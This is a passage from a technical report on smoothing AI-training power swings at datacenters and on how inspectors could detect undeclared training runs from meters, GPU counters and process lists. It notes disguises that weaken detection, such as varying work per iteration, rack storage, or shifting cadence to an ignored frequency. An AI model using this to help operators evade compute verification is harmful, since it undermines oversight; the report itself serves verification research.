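The power meter belongs where the site connects to the grid, because the limits apply there. It must take at least two readings per cycle of the highest frequency of interest, or 40 a second for a band that ends at 20 Hz, and many more in practice. IESO also specifies how to calculate the spectrum. Below 5 Hz, it uses 10-second windows and averages the results over a minute. From 5 Hz upwards, it uses one-second windows and averages over ten seconds. A plot of power against time isn't enough, because Ontario's limit for a 100 MW site is ±0.25 MW, which would be hard to see on a graph scaled to the whole load. The trace Ardestani and colleagues published, in which the training pulses disappear, therefore doesn't establish that the cluster would pass.

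To measure the effect on training, the operator can run the same job on the same GPUs and switch the filler on and off every hour or so, because temperature and network traffic drift during the day. If iteration times vary independently by about 2%, 10,000 iterations in each condition are enough to measure the average slowdown to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. At one iteration per second, that takes just under three hours per condition. The operator should also compare the slowest iterations, since occasional long delays may barely change the average.

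California's draft would make such testing part of connecting to the grid. The customer would submit written procedures for approval, show that the load meets the ramp and variability limits, and give a schedule for any tests that must be done later. A site that failed could face operating restrictions until it fixed the problem.

### What goes wrong, and how it shows

If the filler kernel starts late, power briefly drops at the beginning of each stall, as far as it would without the filler. This dip shows clearly only in a power trace sampled about every millisecond. Averaged over 100 ms, the 5 ms dip in the example looks like a loss of 30 W.

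If the filler kernel yields late, the delay shows up mainly in the iteration times, because the GPU is busy either way. Power may also briefly rise above its normal compute level while both programs run. A loss of 5 ms per iteration would lower the iteration rate from 1 Hz to about 0.995 Hz.

A delay on one GPU can hold up the whole job. Suppose the filler on each GPU has a one-in-a-thousand chance of yielding 20 ms late in a one-second iteration. A test on one GPU would find an average loss of 0.02 ms. On 10,000 GPUs, about ten would be late in every iteration, and the job would run about 2% slower. A late GPU reaches the exchange last and has the shortest stall, so comparing stall lengths between GPUs should reveal it. Heat can also slow some GPUs and make the rest wait. *Lit Silicon* (2025), a study of thermal imbalance between GPUs, found that the faster ones use extra power only to wait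 for the slower ones. It proposes moving some of the power allowance from the fast GPUs to the slow ones, which speeds up training without raising total power. A filler with the same settings on every GPU adds heat and doesn't correct this imbalance.

A filler that runs through MPS, as Firefly and Oracle's do, can also crash the job, because a fault in either program can spread to the other. Small tests are unlikely to reveal how often this happens. If a filler failed once in five years on each GPU, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have a failure about every four and a half hours. The operator should compare restart rates with and without the filler over many GPU-hours, and check the logs for filler errors just before the job died.

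The CPU work that some fillers need can also slow training if it delays the programs that feed data to the GPUs. A GPU that waits when no exchange is under way is a sign of this delay. *Lit Silicon* found that training a language model used only 13.5% of the CPU cores in its servers, so there may be spare capacity for fillers, but a job that prepares images or runs simulations on the CPU could leave much less.

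Thresholds that passed the test may stop working after a driver update, a hardware replacement or a change of model. The filler may then start too late or not at all, which lets the power dips return, or yield too slowly, which lengthens the iterations. The operator should repeat the test after any such change and keep monitoring between tests.

The hardest case is a job that ends abruptly. In the example, power could fall by up to 10 MW almost at once, but a ramp limit of 20 MW per minute would require spreading that fall over 30 seconds. For 100,000 GPUs, the fall would take five minutes under the same limit. The filler has to keep running after the training program stops, but if a fault under MPS ended the job, it may have stopped the filler too. IESO exempts responses to grid events, such as voltage disturbances, from its ramp limit, but it doesn't list software crashes among the exemptions.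 An acceptance test should therefore include killing the job on purpose, first on a few racks, and killing the filler during training.

Choukse and colleagues recommend a separate backup system for failures that get past these defences. It would continuously monitor the site's power spectrum and gently throttle the GPUs if power swings at a dangerous frequency began to grow. If throttling did not help, it would disconnect circuits.

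### Power floors in firmware

A firmware power floor avoids several of these failures because the GPU's own power controller maintains it. On NVIDIA's GB200, the operator programs the floor, the permitted ramp rates up and down, and a stop delay, which is how long an idle GPU stays at the floor before ramping down. The controller uses hardware counters, so it can engage and release the floor very quickly. A cloud provider can also set the floor without the customer's help.

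If the example GPU had a TDP of 1,000 W and a floor at 90% of that, its power swing at the cadence would be about 51 W, slightly less than with the filler. The floor could also handle the end of the job by ramping down slowly after the stop delay. The delay has to be longer than the stalls the operator expects, because a GPU that drops to low power may take a long time to recover. With 10,000 GPUs under a site limit of 20 MW per minute, each GPU's power may change by only 33 W per second, so one that had dropped to 300 W would need 21 seconds to return to full power. A longer delay avoids that wait but uses more energy when the job has actually stopped.

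Choukse and colleagues tested the power floor in two ways. They ran an artificial square-wave load on GB200 hardware with the floor set at 65% of TDP. For a realistic load, they used Microsoft's power simulator to apply a 90% floor to the production trace from H100 racks. The simulated job used 10.5% more energy, but that figure comes from one trace and a high floor, and a job with shorter stalls would waste less.

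The GB200's power floor can't be set above 90% of TDP, which is a problem where the permitted power range is narrow. GPUs may also exceed their TDP for about 50 ms at a time, as long as they average no more than TDP over a second, and these peaks can't be capped below 110% of TDP. Each GPU's power can therefore still vary by 20% of TDP. Choukse and colleagues consider a 100 MW job under a utility limit that allows power to vary by only 10 MW, or 10%, and conclude that the floor alone cannot meet this limit. They suggest adding a filler like Firefly to raise the power further.

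This conclusion depends on the short peaks reaching the utility's meter. Choukse and colleagues say that rack power supplies are usually designed to absorb them. If the power supplies do absorb them, the GPUs' range at the meter shrinks to about 10% of TDP, and the whole site's range is smaller still if its other equipment draws steady power. An operator with good power supplies might therefore still pass, and a measurement at the grid connection would show whether it does.

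Reports of how long the feature lasts also conflict. Oracle says the smoothing built into some newer NVIDIA racks lasts one to two years, depending on use, and rejects it as a long-term answer. Choukse and colleagues confirm that the GB200 has a lifetime counter because the feature's durability is limited, but call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. Neither source gives test data. Oracle was presenting its own software alternative, and NVIDIA engineers helped write the more favourable account, so both have an interest in the answer. The two may also assume different workloads, since wear depends on how often the floor engages and how much extra energy it burns. An operator can use the counter to estimate how long the feature will last under its own workload. If a month of training used up 4% of the rated life, the feature would last about two years at that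 rate.

### Capacitors and batteries

A filler raises the low points of the power curve but doesn't lower the peaks. Energy storage also lowers the peaks, because it charges during stalls and discharges during computation. Smoothing the example GPU's power completely would cut its peak demand on the grid from 1,000 W to its average of 790 W and would require 147 joules of storage.

NVIDIA's GB300 power supplies hold 65 joules per GPU in capacitors, less than half of that. They would suit a partly filled stall much better, because with the filler running, flattening the power in the example takes only about 23 joules, including the short dip at the start. In NVIDIA's test on a rack training a language model, the new supplies cut peak demand by 30% and removed most of the rapid variation. According to Jensen and colleagues, the GB300's capacitors are useful for changes of up to 60 ms, so longer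 stalls need another form of smoothing.

Capacitors also store far too little energy to smooth the drop in power when a job ends. If a site's load fell by 80 MW and its demand on the grid could fall by only 20 MW per minute, storage would have to absorb about 2.7 MWh over four minutes. The capacitors of 100,000 GPUs could hold less than 2 kWh. NVIDIA therefore uses a hardware power burner. When a running average shows that a GPU has gone idle, a driver turns on the burner and holds the power steady in case the job resumes. If it doesn't, the burner tapers off at a rate the grid can handle.

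Batteries hold more energy, and EasyRider, the rack battery system that Jensen and colleagues built, kept a 10 kW test load within both of their chosen limits: a ramp of 10% of rated power per second, and a tight cap on swings above 2 Hz. For a 100 MW site, that ramp is 600 MW per minute, 30 times Ontario's limit, and the cap doesn't cover swings at 1 Hz. The prototype's control equation implies that it reduces a 1 Hz swing by a factor of about 63. That would cut the example GPU's swing from 360 W to just under 6 W, far better than the filler but still above the 3.75 W allowed in Ontario. Slowing the controller to meet Ontario's ramp limit at a 100 MW site would reduce the swing by a further factor of 30, but would need about 30 times as much stored energy to cover the sudden end of a job.

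Wear seems less of a problem for these batteries than for the GB200's floor. Jensen and colleagues' ageing model predicts that capacity would take about 60 years to fall to 80% on a measured H100 trace, and about ten years on a trace with deeper and more frequent swings. These are projections for lightly used cells, and no pack has run that long. The prototype's parts cost about $3,500, or 35 cents per watt, which would add less than 1.25% to the price of a GB200 rack.

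Choukse and colleagues rate rack storage better than fillers and floors on energy use and effect on training, but worst on cost. They propose using storage for the swings within each iteration and a floor or filler for the slow ramps. The floor or filler would also take over if the storage ran out, so the rack and the GPUs would have to exchange information about the remaining charge.

Storage can also be placed where the site connects to the grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) simulated a battery for slow variations combined with a supercapacitor for fast ones. On a model of the north-eastern American grid, the worst frequency swing at any generator fell from 15.1 to 1.3 millihertz. The load was also a model, built from three overlapping training and fine-tuning jobs. Storage there protects the grid but leaves the site's own cables,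 transformers and backup supplies exposed to the full power swing, so Jensen's and Choukse's groups both prefer to put it in the racks.

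## What a facility power meter can still detect

A site can meet its grid operator's limits while its power draw still rises and falls in a clear, regular pattern. The 100,000 GPUs in the earlier example meet Long Island's cap once a filler has cut their swing to 5.5 MW. On a site that draws 150 MW, that swing is nearly 4% of the load, and it repeats once a second for as long as the job runs. An inspector only has to detect the pattern, so a swing far too small to harm a generator may be enough.

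Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for this rhythm and tested it on simulated power. One disguise they tried, called shape filling, raises power during stalls as a filler does. The detector still found every run. This is good evidence that partly filled dips remain detectable, but at the highest fill fractions the result may come from a feature of the simulation that real clusters lack.

### The simulated site

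One workload takes nine-tenths of the simulated site's computing capacity. It is a large training run if the operator is hiding one, and inference if the operator's declaration is true. In both cases, four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt finished models to new tasks, share the remaining tenth. The detector therefore has to pick out the large run's dominant power rhythm from the weaker rhythms of the smaller jobs.

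The training power follows Ko and Zhu's model, with 30% dips and cadences near 1 Hz. The length of each iteration varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 10%, and its power level with a standard deviation of 5% of peak power. Kimpson and colleagues add a slow drift in the cadence. Their inference load combines broadband fluctuations with a slow drift. The simulated meter takes 20 readings a second, each with a random error of about 4 W, or 0.5% of the average reading.

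The detection tests did not use measured power data from data centres. Ko and Zhu took their parameters from published profiles of GPUs and data centres, but could not check the result against a large site because operators keep their power data private. The inference model has even weaker support because it is based only on descriptions of how inference servers work. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of load models for grid studies, also concludes that outsiders cannot confirm the power signatures of real facilities without proprietary data.

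### How the detector follows a drifting cadence

The simplest way to look for training is to compute one spectrum for the whole trace and search it for a narrow peak. On five-minute traces, such a test detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence, but only 59% when the cadence drifted by about 0.1 Hz and 23% when it drifted by 0.4 Hz. The drift spreads the peak over many frequencies until it no longer stands out.

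Kimpson and colleagues instead borrow a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. They cut the trace into 16-second frames that overlap by half, which gives 36 frames in five minutes, and compute a spectrum for each. Together the spectra form a spectrogram, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency over time. The detector searches the 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, each 0.0625 Hz wide. A training run appears as a bright line that may drift in frequency, while inference appears as speckle.

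The detector first measures how far each bin stands out from the others in its frame:

L(k, j) = ln(power in bin k of frame j / median power of the bins in frame j)

A bin with typical power scores 0, and a bin with 2.7 times as much scores 1. The detector then looks for the best path through the chart, choosing one bin k_j in each frame j:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

N is the number of frames, and the maximum is taken over all possible paths. Each bin on a path adds its contrast to the path's score, and each bin the path moves up or down between frames subtracts a penalty λ, set to 1. A path can therefore follow a drifting cadence if the line is bright enough to outweigh the penalties, but it gains little by jumping between random bright spots. Five minutes of data allow about 10⁴⁹ paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all by working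 forward frame by frame and keeping only the best path into each bin.

Inference traces also have a best path, made up of chance fluctuations. In the example Kimpson and colleagues show, it scores 0.73. They set the alarm threshold at about 0.91, which only 1% of the simulated inference traces exceed. At this false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every undisguised training run with up to 0.4 Hz of drift, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. Each percentage comes from 200 training traces and 200 inference traces, so the 1% rate is based on only two false alarms.

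With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, since a day contains 288 windows. For longer observations, Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated inference windows and compute p, roughly the share that score at least as high. They then convert each p into a factor of 1/(2√p), multiply the factors, and raise the alarm if the product passes 1,000. An average inference window has a p of 0.5 and a factor of 0.7, so the product tends to shrink during inference. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 has a factor of about 35, and two such windows are enough for an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days of inference, this test gave three false alarms.

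Of the disguises tested, only varying the amount of work per iteration seriously weakened the tracker. This variation hid up to 73% of five-minute windows, but small training runs then needed 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

### Filling the dips in the simulation

Shape filling is controlled by the fill fraction, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is measured against the compute power of the same iteration. The tracker detected every run at every setting, while the fixed-frequency tests missed a large share of them at the higher settings. These detection results come entirely from simulated power. Kimpson and colleagues also ran a version of the filler on one A100 GPU, but only to measure how much it slowed training.

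The result for partial fills is expected. Filling half of the dip halves the swing at the cadence, which leaves a spectral line with a quarter of the original power. The tracker can add up this weaker line over 36 frames. The result for a complete fill is harder to explain, because there is no dip left to find.

The tracker could also be detecting random changes in power from one iteration to the next. In the power model, each simulated iteration has its own random power level, and a complete fill holds that level through the stall, so the trace has one random step per iteration. The levels have a standard deviation of 5% of the run's peak. That peak is 765 W (nine-tenths of 850 W), so the standard deviation is about 38 W, nearly ten times the meter's error.

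These steps do not produce a line at the cadence. If each level is independent of the last and lasts for a time T, the power spectrum of the staircase is proportional to

[sin(πfT) / (πfT)]².

For one-second iterations, this falls to zero at the iteration frequency of 1 Hz and rises towards lower frequencies. With variation in iteration length and noise within each iteration taken into account, the lowest bin in the search band should hold more than ten times the median power. A path that stayed in that bin would score about 2, more than twice the alarm threshold. The simulated inference has no similar slope strong enough to push the tracker's scores past 0.91 more than 1% of the time.

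The random steps could therefore explain detection at a complete fill. A rough calculation from the model's parameters, again for one-second iterations, suggests that they already outweigh what is left of the line at fill fractions above about 0.8. Kimpson and colleagues do not report which frequencies the tracker followed in these runs, so this explanation is an inference from their equations.

The steps may be much smaller in a real cluster than in the model, which applies one random power level per iteration to the whole training run, as if every GPU's power rose or fell together. Ko and Zhu attribute the variation to changes in GPU state and to runtime effects, many of which probably differ between GPUs. If 10,000 GPUs each varied independently by 5%, their total would vary by only 0.05%. Only variation with a shared cause, such as a batch of data that takes more work to process, would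 not average out.

Real fillers also have faults that the simulation leaves out. They start late, but the simulation changes power only in 50-millisecond steps, which are too coarse to represent a 5-millisecond delay. They also don't match the compute power of each iteration. Meta's filler, for example, runs a number of warps that the operator sets in advance. A mismatch in power or timing that recurs in every iteration restores a power swing at the iteration cadence. A near-perfect real filler could therefore be easier or harder to detect than the completely filled runs in the simulation.

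### How large a residual swing has to be

The important quantity for detection is the remaining swing as a share of everything else on the meter. The illustrative GPU from the acceptance test has a fill fraction of 0.86, but its original dip is so deep that the filler still leaves a dip of 100 W, or 10%. The simulated dips are only 30% deep, so a fill fraction of two-thirds would bring them to the same 10%. By the rough calculation above, the cadence still dominates at that level, so the illustrative GPU is not a near-perfect case.

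The filled GPU swings by 55 W around an average of about 970 W, or 5.7%. This is 11 times the simulated meter's error of 0.5%, and the detector improves on that by combining many readings. If a steady swing has amplitude A and each reading has an independent error σ, then in a frame of n readings the swing stands above the noise in its frequency bin by a factor of about

A²n / (4σ²).

A 16-second frame at 20 readings a second has 320 readings, enough to put the line from the 55 W swing about 10,000 times above the meter's noise. The 7 W swing that the late start alone would leave would still be about 160 times above it, and a swing at Ontario's limit of 0.25% would be 20 times above it. Uneven iterations spread the line over more than one frequency bin and might halve these ratios, but meter noise would still rarely hide a run with filler kernels.

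Other loads are a bigger obstacle. In the simulation, inference power fluctuates so much that its spectrum in the search band is about 10,000 times the meter noise. Kimpson and colleagues tested each disguise separately, so their results do not cover a filled run that shares a meter with a large inference load. They still detected every run when they reduced the training run's share of the site's power from 90% to 20%, but they reassigned that power to the smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own periodic power swings, rather than to inference.

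The equipment between the GPUs and the meter should not hide the iteration cadence by itself. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* notes that a server's power supply holds its input current for one or two mains cycles, so a whole facility takes at least roughly 50 milliseconds to ramp. That is short compared with a one-second iteration. It would make a 5-millisecond dip longer and shallower, but the missing energy would stay the same and the swing at 1 Hz would be almost unchanged.

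Unlike filler, energy storage can remove the swing. By the earlier estimate, the EasyRider battery would leave the example GPU with a swing of just under 6 W, about a tenth of what the filler leaves. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load, but they acknowledge that it would erase the signal at the building's cable. They suggest placing a meter between the storage and the GPUs, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. Because NVIDIA's GB300 capacitors and the EasyRider battery sit inside the racks, an inspector would have to measure much closer to the chips.

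### The meter an inspector needs

Kimpson and colleagues repeated their test with slower meters to find the slowest that works. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging power over no more than half a second. At two readings a second, the tracker still detected nearly every undisguised run. At one a second it detected 33%, and at one every two seconds it did no better than chance.

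Averaging can erase the cadence, just as it can hide stalls from a filler that relies on NVML. An average over a time τ multiplies a swing at frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|.

Averaging power over half a second preserves 64% of a 1 Hz swing's amplitude, while averaging over one second removes the swing entirely. In the simulation, detection fell from 94% to 32% when the averaging window increased from half a second to one second, even at 20 readings a second. The runs still detected with the one-second window presumably had swings at frequencies away from 1 Hz.

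Two readings a second are enough only because of aliasing. At that rate, a meter can follow power swings up to 1 Hz, and faster swings appear at a false, lower frequency, so 1.3 Hz looks like 0.7 Hz. The tracker can still detect them because it looks for any persistent spectral line in the band. Many meters filter out fast variations before sampling to prevent aliasing. Such a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search band.

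An operator's own records may fall well short of this. A 1 Hz swing disappears in the one-second averages that Meta's racks log every few seconds. About a tenth of a 0.9 Hz swing survives the averaging, but readings several seconds apart can't show its true frequency. Ardestani and colleagues report that, further up Meta's power system, the central monitoring software polls critical equipment at most once every three seconds. That is fast enough to keep circuit breakers from tripping, which is the records' purpose, because breakers tolerate an overload for many seconds. But the records would be nearly useless for finding a training cadence, even if the operator handed them over in full.

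As evidence that Meta's filler works, Ardestani and colleagues show a power trace in which the training pulses disappear, but they do not name the instrument that recorded it. If it was the ordinary rack monitoring, a swing near 1 Hz could have remained without appearing in the trace.

Suitable meters are already common. According to Fluke, which makes electrical test instruments, a Class A power-quality meter, the most accurate standard grade, measures over intervals of about 200 milliseconds. Averaging over that interval preserves 94% of the amplitude of a 1 Hz power swing. The same meters also combine their readings into three-second and ten-minute values, and an inspector who kept only those would lose the rhythm of the swings.

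Grid companies also use phasor measurement units, which track voltage and current many times a second. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) rates them highly effective for oscillations between 0.1 and 2 Hz, which includes the whole search band. At higher frequencies, the units' built-in filters can make a swing look smaller than it is.

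| Power record | Averaging time | Readings | Can it show a 1 Hz swing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum found by Kimpson and colleagues | 0.5 s or less | At least 2 per second | Yes, at 64% of its size |
| Meta's rack records | 1 s | One every few seconds | No |
| Class A meter, basic interval | About 0.2 s | About 5 per second | Yes, at 94% |
| Class A meter, combined values | 3 s or 10 min | One per interval | No |
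| Phasor measurement unit | A few mains cycles | Typically 30 or 60 per second | Yes, almost in full |

The inspector also needs to trust the readings. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the inspector owns the meter, chooses its specification and would notice tampering, while the operator controls everything behind it and knows exactly how the detector works. A utility's existing meter might meet these conditions if the utility were independent of the operator.

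### Rhythms at a real data centre

Grid measurements show that rhythms like the simulated ones reach an outside meter. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior and the Need for Long Term Data Analysis* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a 100 MW data centre served by Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. In July 2025, engineers noticed power swings of 10 to 15 MW on a transmission line just after another line had gone out of service, and at first suspected that the grid had become unstable. But the swings came from the data centre's normal operation, and longer records showed that they had been present before the outage.

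In about a year of records, the site's load oscillated at several frequencies, each for days at a time. The most common was 0.2 Hz. A 0.7 Hz oscillation appeared in the summer of 2024 and never returned, and a 0.4 Hz oscillation appeared almost a year after the site opened. In December 2024 the 0.2 Hz peaks shifted continuously in frequency, which a line tracker can follow, unlike a fixed-frequency test.

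Mishra and colleagues do not identify the workload that caused these rhythms. Their timing and the size of the swings are plausible for synchronous training, but other periodic work could produce them too. The measurements support the idea that a strong rhythm is still detectable after passing through a real site's power equipment. They don't establish how often a tracker would identify the cause correctly, and nothing indicates whether the site used fillers.

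The 0.2 Hz rhythm is also below the band that Kimpson and colleagues search, which starts at 0.3 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) considers iterations of one to ten seconds, and any longer than about 3.3 seconds would repeat too slowly to fall within that band. Such a run might still trigger the alarm through its harmonics. A dip every five seconds also produces swings at 0.4 and 0.6 Hz, although a filler would weaken them. The inspector could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but this would make a fast drift harder to follow.

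### Loads that resemble training

The tracker detects a persistent rhythm, whatever causes it. To find out how serious this problem is, Kimpson and colleagues gave the inspector more information than the Viterbi score. They described each trace by several features, including the shape of its repeating cycle, and used three different rules to classify it. All three separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly. They then tried the rules on five simulated loads that do not train a model:

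- a job that carries out every step of training but discards each update
- a job that computes gradients and never updates the weights
- a program unrelated to AI that repeats a loop of kernels with a cycle like that of training
- a GPU power controller that oscillates at 0.4 Hz
- inference requests that arrive in waves, 0.9 times a second

Each rule classified each of these loads as training in at least 97% of traces, partly because of how Kimpson and colleagues made the loads. The first is identical to training in the simulation, and the next two are the training model with small changes. The test therefore shows that the shape of the power can't separate such loads from training, but it doesn't measure how many real sites run them.

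No improvement in the meter or the algorithm would help distinguish the job that discards its updates from training, because both do the same work on the same schedule and draw the same power. Even a probe on the GPU's circuit board would detect the optimiser running. Fortunately, an operator who wants to hide training has no reason to imitate it. Ordinary workloads are more worrying because they could bring suspicion on a site that obeys the rules. A scientific simulation that computes and then exchanges data at every time step might look like the kernel loop. Large batches of inference, such as evaluating a new model on thousands of questions, can also settle into a regular cycle.

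Measurements give some support for the controller oscillation. Kimpson and colleagues found a component between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz in the power of a single A100, which appeared when its load varied but not when the load was constant. This oscillation should matter less on a large cluster because GPU controllers oscillate independently. The combined swing from 10,000 GPUs would be only about 100 times that of one GPU, whereas a synchronous training job would produce a swing 10,000 times as large. Oscillations from equipment that serves the whole building are not weakened in this way. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes an oscillation near 14.7 Hz in Dominion's area that lasted about two hours and came from the input stage of a data centre's backup power units. That frequency is well above the search band, but the case shows that power equipment alone can produce a strong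 and persistent line.

An inspector would need to reset the alarm threshold for each site, ideally using data from periods when the site was known not to be training. If the rules allow some fine-tuning or small training runs, a line may come from a legal job, so the inspector has to judge the job's size, which energy totals bound only weakly. Kimpson and colleagues also suggest keeping a list of the lines that a site's own equipment produces, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments. Compiling the list would require access to the hardware, and an operator who knew its contents could shift a training run's cadence to a frequency the inspector had agreed to ignore.

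## What GPU counters and current probes can show

A filler restores the power that a GPU would otherwise lose during a communication stall, but it doesn't reproduce the other activity of training. It loads the arithmetic units, has much less effect on memory, and sends nothing to other GPUs. A facility meter measures only the combined power of all these parts. Counters on the GPU measure many of them separately, and a current probe beside the GPU records changes far too fast for a facility meter to capture. Two studies from 2026 used such measurements to tell training from other work. Neither ran a filler, so the statements below about how a filler affects the readings are predictions from the counters' definitions and the published designs.

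### Why utilisation hardly changes

The GPU utilisation figure in most monitoring software does not reliably reveal a stall. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of the last sample period in which at least one kernel was running. The period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the GPU. NCCL runs its own kernels to perform an all-reduce, so a GPU can show 100% utilisation throughout the stall while most of the chip is idle, and a filler can't raise that figure. If no kernel ran for 50 milliseconds of each second, a filler would raise a one-second reading only from 95% to 100%.

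NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a monitoring tool for clusters, provides finer counters. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, DCGM reads them once a second by default and at most once every 100 milliseconds, and each value is an average over the interval. NVML offers similar counters under the name GPM. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPM's counters add up activity continuously, so they include short bursts between readings. They have the same 100-millisecond minimum. Readings at that interval are too slow to control a filler but fast enough to study one, since averaging over 100 milliseconds preserves 98% of a 1 Hz swing.

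One of these counters, SM activity, is the fraction of time that an SM has at least one warp on it, averaged over all SMs. If an all-reduce occupied 20 of an H100's 132 SMs, SM activity would be about 0.15 during an unfilled stall. A filler that used every SM would raise it to nearly 1. A related counter, SM occupancy, is the number of warps on each SM as a share of the maximum. A filler like Meta's, which runs a set number of warps on each SM, could produce high SM activity with low occupancy.

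This is a problem for operators as well as inspectors. NVIDIA advises that SM activity below 0.5 probably indicates inefficient GPU use, and some operators will have set alarms on that basis. A filler could keep a GPU's activity and power high even when its training job has stopped making progress. An alarm based on the time since the last completed iteration would be more reliable.

### Arithmetic without memory traffic

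Two DCGM counters should distinguish a stall during which a filler kernel is running from the training around it. Tensor activity is the fraction of cycles in which the Tensor Cores are working. Memory activity is the fraction of cycles in which data moves to or from the GPU's main memory, and in practice it peaks at about 0.8. Training raises both, because its matrix multiplications alternate with kernels that mainly read and write memory. A filler kernel that keeps its data in registers raises only tensor activity.

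An NVIDIA test program shows roughly how such a filler would appear in the counters. It loads the Tensor Cores of an A100 with half-precision multiplications, and the counters show tensor activity of about 0.93 and memory activity of 0.000. During a real stall, the all-reduce would make memory activity somewhat higher. In Meta's cluster, Ardestani and colleagues gave each GPU a network connection of 100 GB per second. A GB200's memory can move about 8 TB per second, so even if every byte were read or written four times, the exchange would use only 5% of the memory bandwidth.

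Ordinary matrix multiplication falls between these cases, and its memory traffic depends on the size of the matrices. Two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices of two-byte numbers and their product take up about 25 MB. They fit in an H100's 50 MB cache, so repeated multiplications could cause almost no memory traffic. With 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, the total is about 400 MB. At 800 trillion operations per second, the multiplication would take 1.4 milliseconds, and moving each matrix once in that time would use about 9% of the H100's memory bandwidth. Real kernels read some of the data from memory more than once, so their traffic would be higher.

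The table gives the readings to expect during a stall in a large training job. All of them are predictions.

| Reading | Unfilled stall | Filled with matrix multiplication | Filled with register-only Tensor Core work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Near 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SM activity | Low | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Tensor activity | Near 0 | High | High |
| Memory activity | A few per cent | Low to moderate | A few per cent |
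| Traffic between GPUs | High | High | High |
| Total GPU power | Low | Near compute level | Near compute level |
| Power of the memory alone | Low | Low to moderate | Low |
| Processes on the GPU | Training job | Training job and filler, if they are separate | Perhaps only the training job |

Suppose the GPU from the acceptance test has a tensor activity of 0.5 and a memory activity of 0.4 during its 700 milliseconds of computation. During the 300-millisecond stall, a register-only filler raises tensor activity to 0.9, while memory activity falls to 0.05. The formula used earlier for power gives a swing in memory activity of 0.18 around an average of about 0.3, or 60%, while the GPU's power swings by only 5.7%. Tensor activity would follow the same cadence but peak during the stalls. Anyone who could read the activity counters every 100 milliseconds would therefore see a strong rhythm, even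 though the filler made the power nearly flat.

At one reading per second, this rhythm disappears. In the example, tensor activity would average 0.62 with the filler and 0.35 without it, while memory activity would average 0.3 either way. An inspector with records of the same job with the filler off could notice the difference. Without those records, the higher tensor figure might come from a program that does a lot of arithmetic, such as inference on long prompts. Even the 100-millisecond pattern would show only that bursts of arithmetic alternated with a different kind of work, and the inspector would still have to establish what that work was.

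### Links, clocks and power readings

A filler should disturb the traffic between GPUs less than it disturbs other readings. DCGM reports the bytes that each GPU sends and receives over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between the GPUs in a server or rack. Traffic to other servers goes through network cards and switches, which have their own counters. The filler exchanges no data, so bursts of traffic that came once per iteration without it should still do so. These bursts aren't proof of training, though, because a large inference system also has to move data between GPUs. Overlapping communication with computation also spreads the bursts out.

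NVML measures traffic over PCIe, a connection between a GPU and its host computer, but its readings are easy to misinterpret. NVIDIA's *Device Queries* states that each reading covers only 20 milliseconds, so software that polls once a second observes traffic only 2% of the time. If the job runs 0.97 iterations per second, successive polls fall at slightly different points in the iteration, and the readings show a false cycle about 33 seconds long. NVIDIA also warns that the PCIe figures may not represent the main flow of data if the GPU and its host use a different connection.

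Power readings have a similar problem, because NVML's standard reading is a one-second average on most GPUs released since 2020. For the example GPU, that reading would be flat at about 790 W without the filler and flat at about 970 W with it. The A100 instead returns an instantaneous value. Newer GPUs offer an instantaneous reading as a separate field, and some also report memory power separately. If instantaneous memory power fell once per iteration while total power stayed level, that would be further evidence of a filler.

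Clock readings are harder to predict. A GPU at its power limit lowers its clock during computation and can raise it again in an unfilled stall, when it needs less power. A filler that also reached the limit would keep the clock down. NVML counts the microseconds during which the power limit has kept the clock down, so in the example such a filler could raise this counter's rate from 700,000 to nearly 1,000,000 microseconds per second. Meta's filler stays well below the power limit and would probably change the counter little.

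### Processes and firmware settings

The process list is the simplest place to look for a filler. NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool lists the processes on each GPU with their names and memory use, and marks those that use MPS. Firefly and Oracle's filler run as separate processes, so each should appear as a second entry on every GPU, under whatever name the operator gave the program. The list doesn't show how much work that program does, because the usual tools can't separate the work of MPS clients. If Meta's filler runs inside the training job's own process, the list will look the same with or without it.

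A power floor in the GPU's firmware leaves a more direct record. The same tool reports whether power smoothing is on, the floor's settings and the remaining life of the circuitry. A drop in remaining life is evidence that the floor has been used, even if the operator has since turned it off. Because the floor runs no kernel, the activity counters during a stall would probably look like those of a GPU without filler, but the power draw would be much too high for so little activity.

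### Classifying work from nine signals

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how much an inspector could learn from the coarse readings. They recorded nine NVML signals once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They chose these signals because reading them does not slow the job. They report that profiling individual kernels adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, too much for anyone to leave the profiler on.

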